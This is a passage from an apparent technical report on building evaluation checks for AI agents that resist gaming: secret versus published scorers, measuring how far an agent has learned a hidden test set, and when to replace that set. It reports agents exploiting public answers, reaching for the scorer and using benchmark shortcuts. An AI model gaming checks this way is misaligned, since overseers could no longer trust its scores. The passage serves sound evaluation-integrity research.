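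Publishing the scorer would remove one reason to break in but make exploits easier to find. In the tests by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, attackers beat the repaired verifier about five times as often after reading its code. Chen's agents exploited answers that were already public. None of these studies compares the same task with a secret and a published scorer, so we can't tell from them how much secrecy contributes to attempts to break in. Researchers could test this by giving the scoring rules to a random half of the agents and counting how many in each half try to reach the scorer.

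Designers can publish the rule for passing and keep only the test cases secret, which leaves an agent with less to discover. They can also use the protocol with a public draw, so that there are no seeds to steal until the developer has frozen the agent. During the check, the key still has to be kept where the agent's tools can't reach it.

### When to replace a check

Measuring how much people have learned about a check is most useful when someone has to write each case by hand, because designers then want to reuse cases for as long as they safely can.

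The most direct way to measure whether a hidden set has been learned is to run a frozen agent on that set and on new cases of the same kind. A higher score on the old set may mean that the agent or its developers have learned it. But the old cases may be easier, so the designers need a second agent for comparison that nobody has trained or selected using the old set, such as an early checkpoint.

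Suppose the current agent averages 0.90 on the old set and 0.80 on the new one, while the early checkpoint averages 0.72 and 0.70. The early checkpoint's scores suggest that the old set is easier by 0.02, so 0.08 of the current agent's 0.10 gap may come from learning the check. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each average comes from 300 independent rollouts, the standard error of the 0.08 estimate is about 0.035. Before measuring this gain, designers should decide how large a gain they will tolerate. They should also use new cases for each measurement, because the developers may start adapting to cases that have already been used.

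EdgeBench saves the agent's work at fixed intervals and scores it with the hidden judge, without showing the agent the result. To track how quickly the agent learns the hidden check, designers could score the same saved versions on new cases and see when the two sets of scores start to diverge.

New cases from the same generator won't reveal that an agent has learned the generator's patterns, such as the fixed position of the match in HPCAgent-Bench. Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a known shortcut by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In their paired comparisons, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. This method works only if somebody has already found the shortcut, so designers also need to read some of the best-scoring runs. Zarov and colleagues reconstructed the three best runs in each environment and looked for many runs with exactly the same score.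 In one environment, 53 of 225 runs ended with the same score as a program that always printed "error".

Designers who can't obtain new cases for a comparison can decide in advance how many times to use a hidden set. Suppose they require 95% confidence that an agent that passes has a violation rate below 2%. By the earlier formula, they can then use a hidden set of 300 rollouts for up to 21 possible agents. If the tester reports only "failed" and testing ends with the first pass, that allows 21 tests. If the developers continue after a pass and use every verdict to choose their next agent, the number of possible agents roughly doubles with each test, and they have to replace the set after 4 tests. Under the same conditions, they could use a set of 1,000 rollouts for 24 tests.
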